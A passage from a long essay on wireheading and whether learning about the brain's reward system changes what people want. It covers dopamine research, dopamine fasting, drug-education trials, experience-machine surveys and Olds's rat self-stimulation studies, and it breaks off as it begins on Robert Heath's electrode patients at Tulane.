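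Descriptions can make people want things they have never tried. Everyone who takes cocaine for the first time does so because of what they have seen or heard. Someone who has never eaten a nectarine may want one on hearing that it tastes like a peach, because she already likes peaches. A sentence about dopamine transporters, however, mentions nothing she already likes. The question is whether learning the mechanism adds anything to the usual descriptions of a drug as fun, dangerous or popular with one's friends.

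### Roy Wise and the pleasure theory

Someone who wanted to act on the neuroscience in the 1980s would have started from a different theory. In 1980 the neuroscientist Roy Wise proposed that dopamine connections turn sensations into "the hedonic messages we experience as pleasure, euphoria or 'yumminess'" (quoted by Berridge and Kringelbach). He also held that an animal deprived of dopamine would lose its pleasure. Kent Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he and most other psychologists and neuroscientists believed the theory at the time.

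Berridge gave up the theory that dopamine is pleasure after rats with almost no dopamine went on licking their lips at sweet tastes. The theory also fitted addiction badly. As Robinson and Berridge explain, repeated use of some drugs makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people react more strongly, which researchers call sensitization. If dopamine were pleasure, these people would enjoy each dose more and could manage with less of the drug, but nobody thinks addiction works that way.

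By the mid-1990s Wise had given up the theory. In remarks published in 1997, he said he no longer believed that the pleasure people feel is proportional to the dopamine in their brains. In 2008 he wrote that "pleasure is not a necessary correlate of dopamine elevations". Berridge and Kringelbach cite supporting experiments in which drugs that suppress dopamine reduced how much people wanted cocaine but not how much they enjoyed it.

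It is then puzzling that cocaine feels good at all. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that extra dopamine makes other people and activities seem more attractive, and that users partly mistake this for pleasure. Cocaine may also stimulate the brain's own opioids, which do increase liking. If so, the fact Byrnes read about transporters doesn't fully explain the pleasure he expects.

Suppose the woman who likes sweets had read Wise in 1985 and decided that she was really after dopamine. Wise later changed his mind about dopamine being the pleasure. If she wanted dopamine because she thought it was the pleasure, she should then have lost interest in it and turned to opioids. If she valued the firing of her dopamine neurons for its own sake, his retraction gave her no reason to change, because the neurons were firing as before. Most people would probably lose interest, which suggests that a desire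 for dopamine acquired from a book is usually a desire for pleasure combined with a belief about the brain.

The credit view allows for an exception, since a woman who had often thought about dopamine at good moments might remain fond of the idea after she stopped believing the theory. We do not know whether anyone like this exists, and we have little chance to find out, because many people never heard that Wise had abandoned the theory. Robinson and Berridge found the old idea even among specialists, quoting a 2016 article by Nora Volkow and colleagues that links addicted people's weaker euphoria to a weaker release of dopamine.

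### Dopamine in everyday talk

People now talk about getting a "dopamine hit" from a message, a purchase or a biscuit, but much of the popular advice is about getting less dopamine. The University of Technology Sydney (2025) describes a fashion for "dopamine fasting", "anti-dopamine parenting" and sitting through flights without screens, books or music. TikTok influencers claim that these practices have rewired their brains.

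Cleveland Clinic traces the term "dopamine fasting" to an article that the psychologist Cameron Sepah published on LinkedIn in 2019. Sepah told MEL Magazine that it was another name for stimulus control, an established technique in which people keep away from the cues that trigger a habit. He admitted that the term was technically incorrect but said that it attracted readers. According to Harvard Health's *Dopamine fasting*, he had six kinds of behaviour in mind:

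- emotional eating
- excessive internet use and gaming
- gambling and shopping
- pornography and masturbation
- thrill-seeking
- recreational drugs

He suggested abstaining for one to four hours at the end of the day, one day each weekend, one weekend each quarter and one week a year. In his LinkedIn post, which Fatherly quotes, he wrote that the aim was to reduce impulsive behaviour, not dopamine.

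Del Castillo (2019) reports in *Silicon Valley takes on 'Dopamine Fasting 2.0' to battle bad habits, addiction* that Sepah believes overstimulation can eventually make people less sensitive to dopamine. Harvard Health replies that avoiding stimulating activities does not lower dopamine, and that fasters are wrong to think a break refills depleted stores.

Some people took the name "dopamine fasting" literally. European CEO's *Dopamine fasting might improve productivity* recounts how the bioengineer Janey Muñoz ran into an acquaintance in San Francisco who cut their conversation short because he was on a dopamine fast and did not want to get too much dopamine. Others gave up music, exercise, food or unnecessary talking.

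The man in San Francisco gave up a conversation because of a description of his reward signal, so he is a better example than Byrnes of knowledge shifting someone's attention to the mechanism. But he wanted less of the signal, and he probably wanted that for the sake of something else. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is dopamine fasting the path to enlightenment, or just another celebrity thing?* (2020) reports that people fast to gain discipline and a feeling of mastery, or to make everyday tasks more fun. If low dopamine brought him none of these benefits, he would have no reason to keep avoiding his friends.

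Other fasters do use the idea to pursue reward. Harvard Health describes people who take a "tolerance break" in the hope that food, sex and company will feel more intense when they return to them. Popular dopamine talk comes closest to wireheading here, because these people are trying to adjust their own reward system. But they want stronger feelings from the things that normally cause them, and would presumably be disappointed if their neurons fired more and food tasted the same. With drugs, the plan could also backfire. Robinson and Berridge note that intermittent use is important in producing sensitization, so someone who spaced out doses to get more pleasure might end up wanting the drug more without enjoying it more.

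People also use the word "dopamine" to rank activities by standards that have little to do with dopamine. Happiful recommends seeking "deeper dopamine highs" from a long conversation with a friend or a book that has sat by the bed for months, instead of an hour of online shopping. A man who had tried fasting told MEL Magazine that he wanted the right things to stimulate his dopamine instead of the wrong ones, and added, "The amount I craved reading a book was insane." Dazed mentions going for sushi, taking a bath and going to the gym. Nobody in these examples measured which activity released more dopamine. They already thought books and friends were worth more than shopping and hoped to make their cravings match, as the evidence view predicts.

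Popular books also use dopamine to recommend restraint. In *Dopamine Nation* (2021), the psychiatrist Anna Lembke argues that people surrounded by easy pleasures need to abstain from some of them. The Hospitalist reports that she recommends a four-week fast from a person's "drug of choice", usually a single substance or behaviour. Her readers learn about dopamine as a reason to distrust some of their wants.

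For others, the neuroscience is mainly an explanation. *Displacing Problems*, an interview study of people troubled by their use of pornography, includes a participant who had read about dopamine receptors and deltaFosB, a protein that accumulates in the brain. He said the reading had helped him, at least somewhat, to realise why he felt as he did. Another participant spoke of needing "the hit", though he equated it with a feeling.

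This evidence does not show how common each use is. Magazines look for unusual stories, so they are more likely to cover a man who runs away from conversations than one who learns about dopamine and carries on as before. *A Literature Review on Holistic Well-Being and Dopamine Fasting* sets out the benefits that proponents claim and the objections of critics, but does not establish what fasters ultimately want. Researchers could ask people who talk about dopamine hits whether they would want one they could not feel.

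### Lessons about drugs and the brain

School drug education gives us better evidence than magazine stories, because researchers can teach one group about the brain and compare it with another. Many pupils have never used the drugs and know them only by description. If learning how reward works in the brain showed people that they had wanted the neural signal all along, these lessons might make them more willing to try drugs.

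*An on-line school-based substance use harm reduction programme* (Debenham, Birrell and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of a course called the Illicit Project in eight Australian secondary schools, with 950 pupils aged about 16. Five schools taught the course over three classes, while the other three gave their usual health education. The researchers assigned whole schools to each group so that pupils in different groups would not share a classroom. They asked the pupils about their drug use at the start and after 6 and 12 months.

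Most kinds of drug use grew more slowly in the schools that taught the course. The researchers expressed the difference as an odds ratio, which compares how fast the odds of using a substance changed in the two groups over a year. For example, if the odds of binge drinking tripled in the comparison schools, a ratio of 0.33 would mean the odds stayed about level in the schools that taught the course.

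| Substance or behaviour | Odds ratio for annual change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Binge drinking | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.89 |
| Nicotine | 0.80 | 0.52 to 1.23 |
| MDMA | 0.14 | 0.02 to 1.00 |
| Cocaine | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.64 |
| Prescription drug misuse | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.54 |

The nicotine result is compatible with no effect, and the trial found little evidence of an effect on cannabis use. The interval for cocaine is wide, so the benefit could be anywhere from moderate to very large. Only 63 percent of the pupils completed the last questionnaire, and heavier users may have been more likely to drop out. Still, there is no sign in the results that pupils who learned about the brain became keener on drugs.

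We cannot credit the neuroscience alone with the improvement. According to Positive Choices, the course also covered harm reduction and mental health, with interviews and activities to help pupils apply what they learned. The lessons might have worked as well without the neuroscience. Learning about the mechanism might also have made drugs slightly more attractive to pupils, with the practical advice outweighing that effect.

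*This is your brain on drugs* (Harris, Doyle and colleagues, 2013) tested a five-lesson science course from the US National Institutes of Health on how alcohol and drugs affect the brain. Eight classes with 133 pupils took the course, and five classes with 89 pupils had their normal lessons. Immediately afterwards, 7 percent of the pupils who took the course had smoked in the past month, against 21 percent of the others. Among pupils who had used cannabis one to five times before the study, 5 percent of those who took the course had used it recently, against 35 percent of the others. Six to eight months later, all the differences had disappeared. The knowledge seems to have discouraged use for a while but not to have permanently changed what the pupils wanted.

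Neither study reported why pupils used drugs. Rezapour, McLean and colleagues (2025) did ask about motives in *Efficacy of a neuroscience informed psychoeducation intervention*. They gave 68 American undergraduates a phone app with four 20-minute sessions on the brain, drugs and mental skills. One session covered incentive salience, the scientific name for wanting. Afterwards, the students reported less binge drinking and less use of nicotine and cannabis. But their average rating of the statement that drinking "gives me a pleasant feeling" hardly changed, from 2.21 to 2.27. The equivalent rating for cannabis went from 2.60 to 2.75. Both changes were within the range of chance.

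Of the results from the three studies, these answers come closest to measuring whether people who learn about reward become more interested in feeling good, and they show no sign of it. However, the study had no control group, and many of the students used few drugs or none. The researchers also counted continued abstinence as a positive change, which makes the app look more effective than it may have been.

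### Brain-based explanations of addiction

People may also give too much weight to an explanation because it mentions the brain. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* (Racine, Sattler and Escande, 2017) describes an experiment by Deena Weisberg and colleagues in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological findings more satisfying to ordinary readers and to students taking a neuroscience course, but not to experts. Other researchers later ran ten experiments with 1,971 people and found that written neuroscience had more of this effect than brain images, which had none.

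If the woman who likes sweets thinks a few facts about dopamine explain more than they do, she may conclude that dopamine was the point of eating sweets, and start to want it. Knowing a little neuroscience might then be more likely to mislead her than knowing a lot.

Racine and colleagues tested how much brain-based explanations change people's opinions of addiction. They randomly assigned 2,378 Germans to read a short text on the neurobiology of addiction, see a brain image, do both, or do neither. The participants then judged how much free will people addicted to alcohol or cocaine have. The text and image together lowered the free will ratings for people addicted to cocaine, but the effects were modest overall. Participants' education and self-reported knowledge of neuroscience mattered more than the text or image.

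A more precise method is to give everyone the same everyday explanation of an addiction and add the brain mechanism for half of them. Researchers who did this found that adding the mechanism made readers see the addiction as less a matter of free choice. The effect was largest when the everyday explanation was poor self-control, and small when it was that drugs make wanting stronger. But these readers were judging addiction in general, and people can decide that addicts have little choice without wanting anything new themselves.

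Other experiments have asked people about their own habits. Movendi International, an organisation that campaigns against alcohol, describes two experiments in which researchers randomly assigned student drinkers to read one of two sets of quotations from scientific papers. One set described addiction as a brain disease, the other as a choice based on what a person values. In the first experiment, students who got the brain-disease quotations scored 2.95 on average for readiness to change, against 3.32 for the other group, a medium difference (0.58 standard deviations). In the second, with 155 weekly drinkers, the scores were 3.18 and 3.40, a fairly small difference (0.33 standard deviations). The experimenters also measured desire for alcohol, self-control and confidence, and found no significant differences.

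A brain-based account may have weakened the students' motivation to cut down without making alcohol more attractive. The cause is not certain, because the quotations about choice could have raised readiness instead. The brain-disease account also told students that addiction is compulsive, and people who hear that they cannot stop have a reason not to try, whether or not they know anything about dopamine.

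Technology Networks reports a related experiment in which one group read a message emphasising that people can change their substance use, and another read about addiction as a disease. The first group was more willing to seek counselling, but the groups did not differ in willingness to take medication. Wiens, in *The chronic disease concept of addiction*, gave people with mild to moderate alcohol addiction different accounts of their condition and asked about their sense of agency, shame and stigma. None of these experiments asked participants about the reward signal, so they cannot show whether an explanation makes people value it.

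### Testing whether neuroscience training changes values

No study appears to have tested whether training in neuroscience makes people more hedonistic, changes how many drugs they take or alters their values more generally. The drug lessons described above are too short, and contain too much practical advice, to substitute for such training. A survey of neuroscientists would be easy to run but hard to interpret, because people's reasons for choosing the field could affect their behaviour before any training. Some choose it because a relative is addicted, and others because they are curious about altered states of mind.

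Suppose a survey found that 30 percent of neuroscience graduates had tried a stimulant drug, compared with 20 percent of history graduates. This gap of ten percentage points could have existed before their training. If the figures on entering university were 25 and 15 percent, each group rose by five points, and the effect we could attribute to neuroscience would be (30 − 25) − (20 − 15) = 0. This calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without their courses, but people drawn to drugs might try more of them each year whatever they studied.

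A better study would use a lottery to allocate places in an oversubscribed course on the neuroscience of reward. Researchers would compare all the winners, including those who dropped out, with all the losers, since people who finish a neuroscience course may differ from those who abandon it. The losers would take an equally demanding course on another area of biology, such as digestion, so that both groups would learn biology and spend time with science students, but only the winners would study reward.

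The study would also need a third group that received only warnings about drugs, to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the neuroscience. It would have to record which participants had already taken drugs, because a lecture on cocaine may remind an experienced user of a feeling that Byrnes has never had.

Such a study would need about 680 students in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting, at the usual significance level, a rise in first-time drug use from 10 to 15 percent. Researchers could use fewer students if they measured values on a scale. But a general questionnaire about hedonism would not separate wanting the feeling from wanting the signal, so the researchers would also have to ask students how much they would value a burst of dopamine they could not feel.

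The researchers could also teach some students Wise's original pleasure theory, ask what they wanted, and afterward explain why he abandoned it. Students who had come to want dopamine as a means to pleasure should then lose interest in it. Any who still wanted it, and had no other reason to, would be the first people known to value the signal itself from description alone.

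## People offered an experience machine

Philosophers have imagined a machine that produces good experiences by stimulating the brain, and since 2010 several researchers have asked people whether they would use it. Such a machine would give people who read about dopamine an easy way to act on what they learned, which they now lack.

### Nozick's offer

In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate your brain so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You pick two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years. While in the tank, you think everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside.

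Nozick expects us to refuse the machine for three reasons. We want to do certain things, such as write a novel, and often want the experience of doing them only because we want to do them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. Finally, the machine limits us to a world made by people, and many of us hope for contact with something deeper. He thinks this explains why people argue so fiercely about psychoactive drugs, which some see as small experience machines and others as a route to a deeper reality.

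In Nozick's 1989 version, you enter the machine for life and forget that you chose to. The machine can add surprises at random. Nozick asks whether we would want our children to have a very satisfying life in which their friends only pretended to admire their work and their spouses secretly had affairs. He thinks few of us would. But he does not object to short visits, and says the pleasures might be "quite acceptable in limited doses". He accepts that people want pleasant experiences, but denies that this is all they want.

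### What a refusal can show

Nozick's machine offers users the experiences they choose, which need not be pleasant. The woman who likes sweets could choose a lifetime of caramels or a polar expedition with frostbite. Nozick doesn't specify how often her dopamine neurons would fire. If she came to expect every caramel, the prediction errors would shrink as they do in ordinary life, so she might get no more of the dopamine signal in the machine than outside it.

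Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, points out that the experience machine offers a rich life with many opportunities, possibly including the pursuit of truth, beauty or philosophy, rather than bare pleasure. Someone who accepts may want to feel that she is a great novelist, and may not want a device that would make her equally happy while she stared at a wall.

Of the four things she might value, the machine offers the feeling, along with a convincing imitation of the outcome. Refusing it would show that she does not want good experiences above everything else. Her refusal would be evidence against a strong wireheading drive only if she believes the machine would give her more of the signal. It would be little evidence against a weak drive, because accepting would mean giving up her whole life outside the tank.

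A refusal might also have a hedonistic cause. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay in the real world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* replies that most people choose the less pleasant life, so Silverstein has to appeal to unconscious desires for which there is no evidence. It accepts the weaker claim that people refuse partly because the thought of plugging in distresses them, just as fear of the dentist keeps people from treatment that would spare them pain. On Garson's reinforcement hedonism, pleasure could also sustain a sincere wish for real friends.

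### How many people refuse

For decades philosophers assumed they knew how people would respond to the experience machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dan Weijers listed 28 scholars who thought the machine refuted hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers tested the assumption by surveying students in four first-year marketing and philosophy classes. Each student read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's, 66 (84 percent) preferred reality.

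Professional philosophers answer much as the students did. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 77 percent of 1,642 philosophers said they would not enter an experience machine and 13 percent said they would. Bourget and Chalmers say in *Editors' thoughts* that they asked only "would you enter?" and let respondents fill in the details.

People often change the scenario in ways that affect their choice. Weijers asked his students to explain their choices, and about a third of those who refused had rejected the terms of the offer, for instance because they worried that the machine would not work properly. Another 9 percent thought it would be depressing to come out every two years. Some said they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had told them to set these aside. Löhr found in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* that philosophers also change the scenario.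 Of the philosophers who chose reality, 46 percent had ignored or embellished it, compared with 39 percent of laypeople. One philosopher, for example, objected that his girlfriend would be sad.

If a student refuses the experience machine because it might break down, her refusal doesn't show whether she values the experiences, let alone the neural signal.

### People who are already inside

Felipe De Brigard, then a philosophy graduate student, reversed the offer in 2010. In his scenario, as described in The Chronicle of Higher Education, a stranger comes to your door and explains that you have been in an experience machine by mistake and that your life so far has been a computer program. You can stay or return to reality. In the original wording, quoted in the blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022), you will forget the conversation if you stay.

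De Brigard asked undergraduates who had not studied philosophy to imagine that they were already in an experience machine and could return to reality. He varied what he told each group of 24 about their real lives. Of those told nothing, 54 percent wanted to return, compared with 13 percent of those told they were in a maximum security prison and 50 percent of those told they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

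If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick thought, most people should want to leave the machine, especially for a life in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people prefer the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call this status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. It would explain why people who believe they are in reality want to stay, and why many who imagine themselves in a machine do too. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still defends this explanation and adds that people avoid risk.

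With so few students, though, the difference between 54 and 50 percent is a single person, and the margin of error on each figure is about 20 percentage points. De Brigard did not give any of his students Nozick's original scenario, so we have to compare them with samples from other studies. His reversed scenario also has the bias it was meant to expose, because anyone who prefers the familiar will now lean toward staying in the machine.

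#### Smith's objections

The philosopher Basil Smith criticised De Brigard's samples for being too small and including too many students, and said De Brigard had given too little information about his procedure. Smith also noticed that the two offers affect relationships differently. Someone who leaves De Brigard's machine loses everyone she has ever known and starts again among strangers, so she may stay to keep her friends rather than because she prefers what is familiar. When Smith surveyed a more varied group in two countries and stressed that people would have to start a new life outside, 71 percent stayed, compared with 59 percent in a similar scenario of De Brigard's.

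Weijers accepts that the loss of relationships may have exaggerated the bias in De Brigard's results, but thinks some bias would remain without that loss. He also thinks the similarity between Smith's 71 percent and De Brigard's 59 percent suggests that students' answers are not very unusual.

Smith's other objection applies to every survey of this kind. He thinks respondents cannot put themselves in the state of mind of someone really facing such a decision. Weijers responded in *We can test the experience machine* (2012), and Smith replied in the same journal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes respondents' detachment as an advantage, because people who are not frightened or excited should reason better about what makes a life good.

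That may be a good reply on behalf of philosophers who want to know what is good for us. But it helps much less in predicting what a person would do with a real device, and on that question Smith's objection seems right.

### Taking the biases out

Weijers tried to design a scenario that favoured neither side. A stranger named Boris has just discovered that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he will not remember choosing. Respondents imagine that they have tried a machine and found it vastly more enjoyable than real life. They then say what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on his family and friends.

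In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) reports that about 55 percent of some 80 students chose the machine for Boris, a stranger who had divided his past between real life and the machine, compared with 16 percent who had accepted Nozick's machine for themselves. Three changes to the story account for the gap. Removing distractions from Nozick's version raised acceptance by 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and giving the stranger a divided past added another 12. The divided past had made the same difference in an earlier round of surveys, where 75 of 124 students chose the machine with it and 45 of 93 without it.

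Rowland (2017) argues in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that someone can value reality and still think that a large gain in pleasure outweighs it. The machine in this scenario is much more pleasant than reality, so the result doesn't show that about half of people value only how life feels. De Brigard's students seem to have weighed pleasure against reality, since far more of them wanted to avoid prison than wanted to avoid Monaco. Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way and put it to 81 people online, 73 of whom chose real life. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

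One person could give all the majority answers, even though they look contradictory. Suppose the woman who likes sweets gives ordinary life 60 points for enjoyment and life in the machine 90. She adds 20 points if a life is real. When she is choosing for herself, she also adds 25 points to the life she already has. With these invented numbers, her choices would match those of most respondents.

| Scenario | Score for real life | Score for the machine | Her choice | Majority choice in the survey |
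|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine, for herself | 60 + 20 + 25 = 105 | 90 | Real life | Real life (84 percent) |
| Weijers's stranger, who has lived in both | 60 + 20 = 80 | 90 | Machine | Machine (55 percent) |
| Rowland's stranger, equally happy in both | 60 + 20 = 80 | 60 | Real life | Real life (90 percent) |

If Morillo is right that pleasure is the reward signal and that people want nothing else, the extra 20 and 25 points disappear. Everyone who understood the offer should then choose the machine in the first two cases, by 90 points to 60, and be indifferent in the third. But nearly half of Weijers's students chose real life for Boris even though the machine was far more enjoyable. Only one of the 73 people who chose real life in Rowland's survey said it made no difference.

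Rowland's 90 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the survey had no option for "equally good" and that respondents could choose reality without giving up any pleasure. Even someone who is 99 percent sure that only pleasure matters has a reason to choose reality under those conditions, in case she is wrong. So Rowland shows that most people give reality some weight, but that weight could be tiny. Weijers's scenario is better evidence that some people give it a lot of weight, because they had to sacrifice enjoyment to choose it.

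### When friends and family have gone

In his 2018 survey, Weijers followed up Smith's point about relationships. He asked 140 Americans, recruited online, to imagine that it was 2062 and they had been offered a permanent place in a machine where life is more enjoyable and varied, with none of the usual illness or disability. No real people would be in the machine with them, but they would meet improved versions of all their favourite people. Of the participants, 42 percent thought they should accept.

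Another 101 people read the same story, with the added detail that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own and could not be reached in reality or anywhere else. Of this group, 68 percent said they would accept, 26 percentage points more than among those who read the story without that detail.

Much of what people call a wish to stay in reality therefore seems to be a wish to stay with particular people. This is roughly what the credit view predicts, since on that view people turn down a source of reward when accepting it would mean losing things they already care about. The result is harder to explain on the evidence view, because once the real friends were out of reach, most respondents were willing to accept imitations, even though they knew when choosing that the company would be false. But respondents may also have read the extra sentence as a recommendation,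 since everyone they trusted had entered the machine.

Weijers also found that people were more willing to accept the first offer if they had felt depressed more often in the past week, were interested in virtual reality, or disliked ambiguity and disagreement. He warns that he tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these links could be due to chance. The link with depression is plausible, though, because people who enjoy their lives less have more to gain from entering the machine.

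### Pills and pure pleasure

An experience machine replaces everything a person experiences, while a drug or an electrode can change how she feels without changing the world she perceives. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the two in 2018, 29 percent of respondents said they would accept a short version of Nozick's machine, and 53 percent said they would accept a pill that provided the pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these as separate thought experiments, because someone on the pill would still see the world correctly, much as people do on amphetamines or cocaine, but her feelings would no longer fit her circumstances.

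The pill is the more useful case for the question of wireheading because it acts on the feeling directly. About half of the respondents had no objection to it, which suggests that many people who refuse the machine do so because they don't want to leave their lives, and they may not mind pleasure that has an artificial cause. The pill is also more familiar than a tank, which could account for some of the difference.

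Britons were less keen on a happiness drug. The World Database of Happiness's *Study BBC (2006)* gives the results of a telephone survey of 1,001 people aged 15 and over. Interviewers described a legal, over-the-counter drug that made people feel happy and had no side effects, and asked respondents whether there would be occasions when they would take it. Of those surveyed, 527 answered "definitely not", 194 "probably not", 145 "probably" and 117 "definitely", so 26 percent leaned toward yes.

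Taken literally, this means that most people would refuse a harmless hour of happiness even if accepting it meant giving up nothing else they cared about, and so lack even a weak drive toward the feeling. That is hard to believe of a country where drinking in pubs is so common. Respondents may not have believed the promise about side effects, or may have disliked the idea of being someone who takes drugs to feel happy. Byrnes says that shame leads some users to disown a craving, and shame could also affect what people tell an interviewer.

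Inglis's scenario came closest to offering pleasure alone. She described a machine that produces a constant high like heroin's, with no virtual world, and a future in which every sentient being is connected to one. Among her respondents, at a university in China, 5.3 percent agreed that this was a good future we should want to achieve.

This is strong evidence that few people regard pleasure as the only thing that matters for the world, but much weaker evidence about what they would do with a machine of their own. Inglis asked about everyone's future, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this invites a moral judgment. Someone could think it terrible for all of humanity to lie in bed on heroin and still want to take some himself. Respondents may also have imagined that a life without events would be boring, even though the scenario described constant pleasure.

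None of these offers separates the neural event from the feeling. Researchers do not appear to have surveyed people on whether they would accept a burst of dopamine firing they could not feel.

### People who know about the reward system

No one appears to have run a survey that taught some respondents about reward circuitry before offering them the machine. Studies of real brain technology address related questions. Sattler and Pietralla (2022), in *Public attitudes towards neurotechnology*, asked 1,090 Germans about brain stimulation devices, and varied whether the device required surgery and whether it treated an illness or enhanced a healthy person. They did not offer pleasure. *Researchers’ perspectives on scientific and ethical issues with transcranial direct current stimulation* reports that most of the scientists surveyed had themselves tried the weak scalp currents they study, mainly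 to learn what it felt like before using it in research. Few had used it to enhance or treat themselves, though about 30 percent said they would if they thought it necessary. These experts were curious about the device but not especially attracted to it, though it was not designed to stimulate reward.

Some people who discuss wireheading for fun have published their opinions of it. In *why no wireheading*, a thread on the rationalist forum LessWrong, a writer called muflax asks what could be wrong with a device that finds all of a person's reward circuitry and stimulates it directly, like a much better heroin. He says he cannot understand what other people mean by valuing things in the outside world. As far as he can tell, everything he does is an attempt to predict and obtain rewards.

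Muflax comes as close as anyone to the person the target view describes, who learns about reward and concludes that he had wanted it all along. But he explains that by "reward" he means any enjoyable feeling. He would presumably have no interest in a device that activated his dopamine neurons without making him feel anything, so even he seems to value the feeling and not the neural event.

Most people who replied did not want the device, and several explained why by distinguishing wanting from liking. One agreed that the pleasure of good food is the same whatever produces it, but would not want to feel powerful or knowledgeable without being so. Another expected that he would happily use the device for the rest of his life if he had access to it, but he preferred not to start because he would currently rather make art. He also knew people who said they would take it immediately.

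In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, takes a position similar to that of people who refuse the machine. He cares whether people are free and bring about their own futures, and says that what he values here cannot be reduced to how active anyone's pleasure centre is.

People who join such discussions are not typical, and many had argued about the subject before. But their answers show that someone can understand the difference between wanting and liking, seriously consider direct stimulation, and turn it down. The knowledge did not decide their answers either way.

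### Imagined machines and real ones

De Brigard points to Second Life, an online world whose users find meaning and fulfilment there. These users are a poor check on the surveys because they have not given up the things that most respondents wanted to keep. They know that the world is virtual, can log out, and spend their time with other real people.

Patients with electrodes in reward areas have had something much closer to the device muflax describes, and some have asked for more stimulation. That does not prove that the students who refused Nozick's machine were wrong about themselves. The students were judging a permanent move that would mean giving up everything else, whereas a patient can press a button for a few seconds and then go home. The patient also knows where the feeling comes from, which a person in Nozick's tank has forgotten.

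The students had also never felt what they were refusing. Weijers tells his respondents that they have tried the machine and remember how enjoyable it was, but they have only read a description. According to the credit view, only a real and surprising reward makes the button attractive. A woman could therefore sincerely refuse an electrode, receive one soon afterwards for medical reasons, and be asking for more current within a month. The LessWrong contributor who declined the device predicted this change in himself, since he expected to enjoy it for the rest of his life if he used it.

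Illness also complicates the comparison. Surgeons implant electrodes in people who are ill, and Weijers's results suggest that unhappy people are more willing to accept even an imaginary machine. If patients want stimulation more than first-year marketing students do, the cause could be the current or the unhappiness that led them to surgery. Researchers could separate the two by asking patients before surgery how much they would give up for a pleasant current, then comparing their answers with what they did once they had the button.

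## Robert Heath's patients at Tulane

Starting in 1950, Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans, put electrodes into the brains of about a hundred people. He gave some of them a button that switched on the current, an idea that came from experiments on rats.

### What rats did for the current

In the early 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University were trying to repeat a Yale finding that a current in one area of a rat's brain made the animal avoid whatever it had just been doing. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, some of their electrodes ended up in the wrong place, and the rats with these electrodes kept going back to the corner where they had received the current. When Olds and Milner let the rats switch on the current with a lever, some pressed it more than 1,000 times an hour. When the current stopped, they pressed a few more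 times and went to sleep.

In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), Olds and Milner used a cautious term for the effect, since "positive reinforcement" means only that an animal repeats what it did. Two years later Olds was writing about "pleasure centers", which is a claim about how the current feels.

Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reports that a rat in a box with a pedal that delivered no current stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the only opening, and about five times an hour after that. When each step delivered up to half a second of current to the right place in the brain, the rate rose to between 200 and 7,000 an hour, depending on the site. Olds at first suspected that being shut in a small box made the rats press compulsively, so he made them run a maze to reach the pedal.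 Their first run on the first day took more than 100 seconds on average, and their first runs on the next three days took about 50, 30 and 12 seconds. Before each of these later runs, the rats had received no current since the previous day, so the attraction had lasted overnight.

He also measured how much pain the rats would endure to stimulate themselves. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever and then had to cross an electrified grid to reach another. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks to their feet for the current than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts an unpublished story in which macaques would not let go of the device that delivered their current, and a mechanic at the air-force base where they lived had to pull it away with a motor built to retract an aeroplane's landing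 gear.

The effect was not this strong at every site. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and began again at the same rate. A rat with an electrode in the septal area, further forward, pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had 24 hours. Olds took this as real satiation. The difference matters for Heath's patients because he was mainly interested in the septal area.

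At some sites, the current's appeal depended on the animal's other appetites. Olds castrated a male rat that had an electrode in the caudate nucleus, another forebrain structure, and then raised and lowered its testosterone with injections. The rat pressed for a weak current when the hormone was high, but ignored a current more than three times as strong when it was low. This is close to what Butler said about food and stones, since the rat needed an appetite for the current to act on.

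### The patients and the electrodes

Heath founded Tulane University's department of psychiatry and neurology in 1949. Baumeister (2000), in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*, says that Heath's electrode research began in 1950 and continued for three decades. Heath first used electrodes to treat schizophrenia and later tried them for many other conditions. Most of the early patients came from the back wards of the state mental hospitals.

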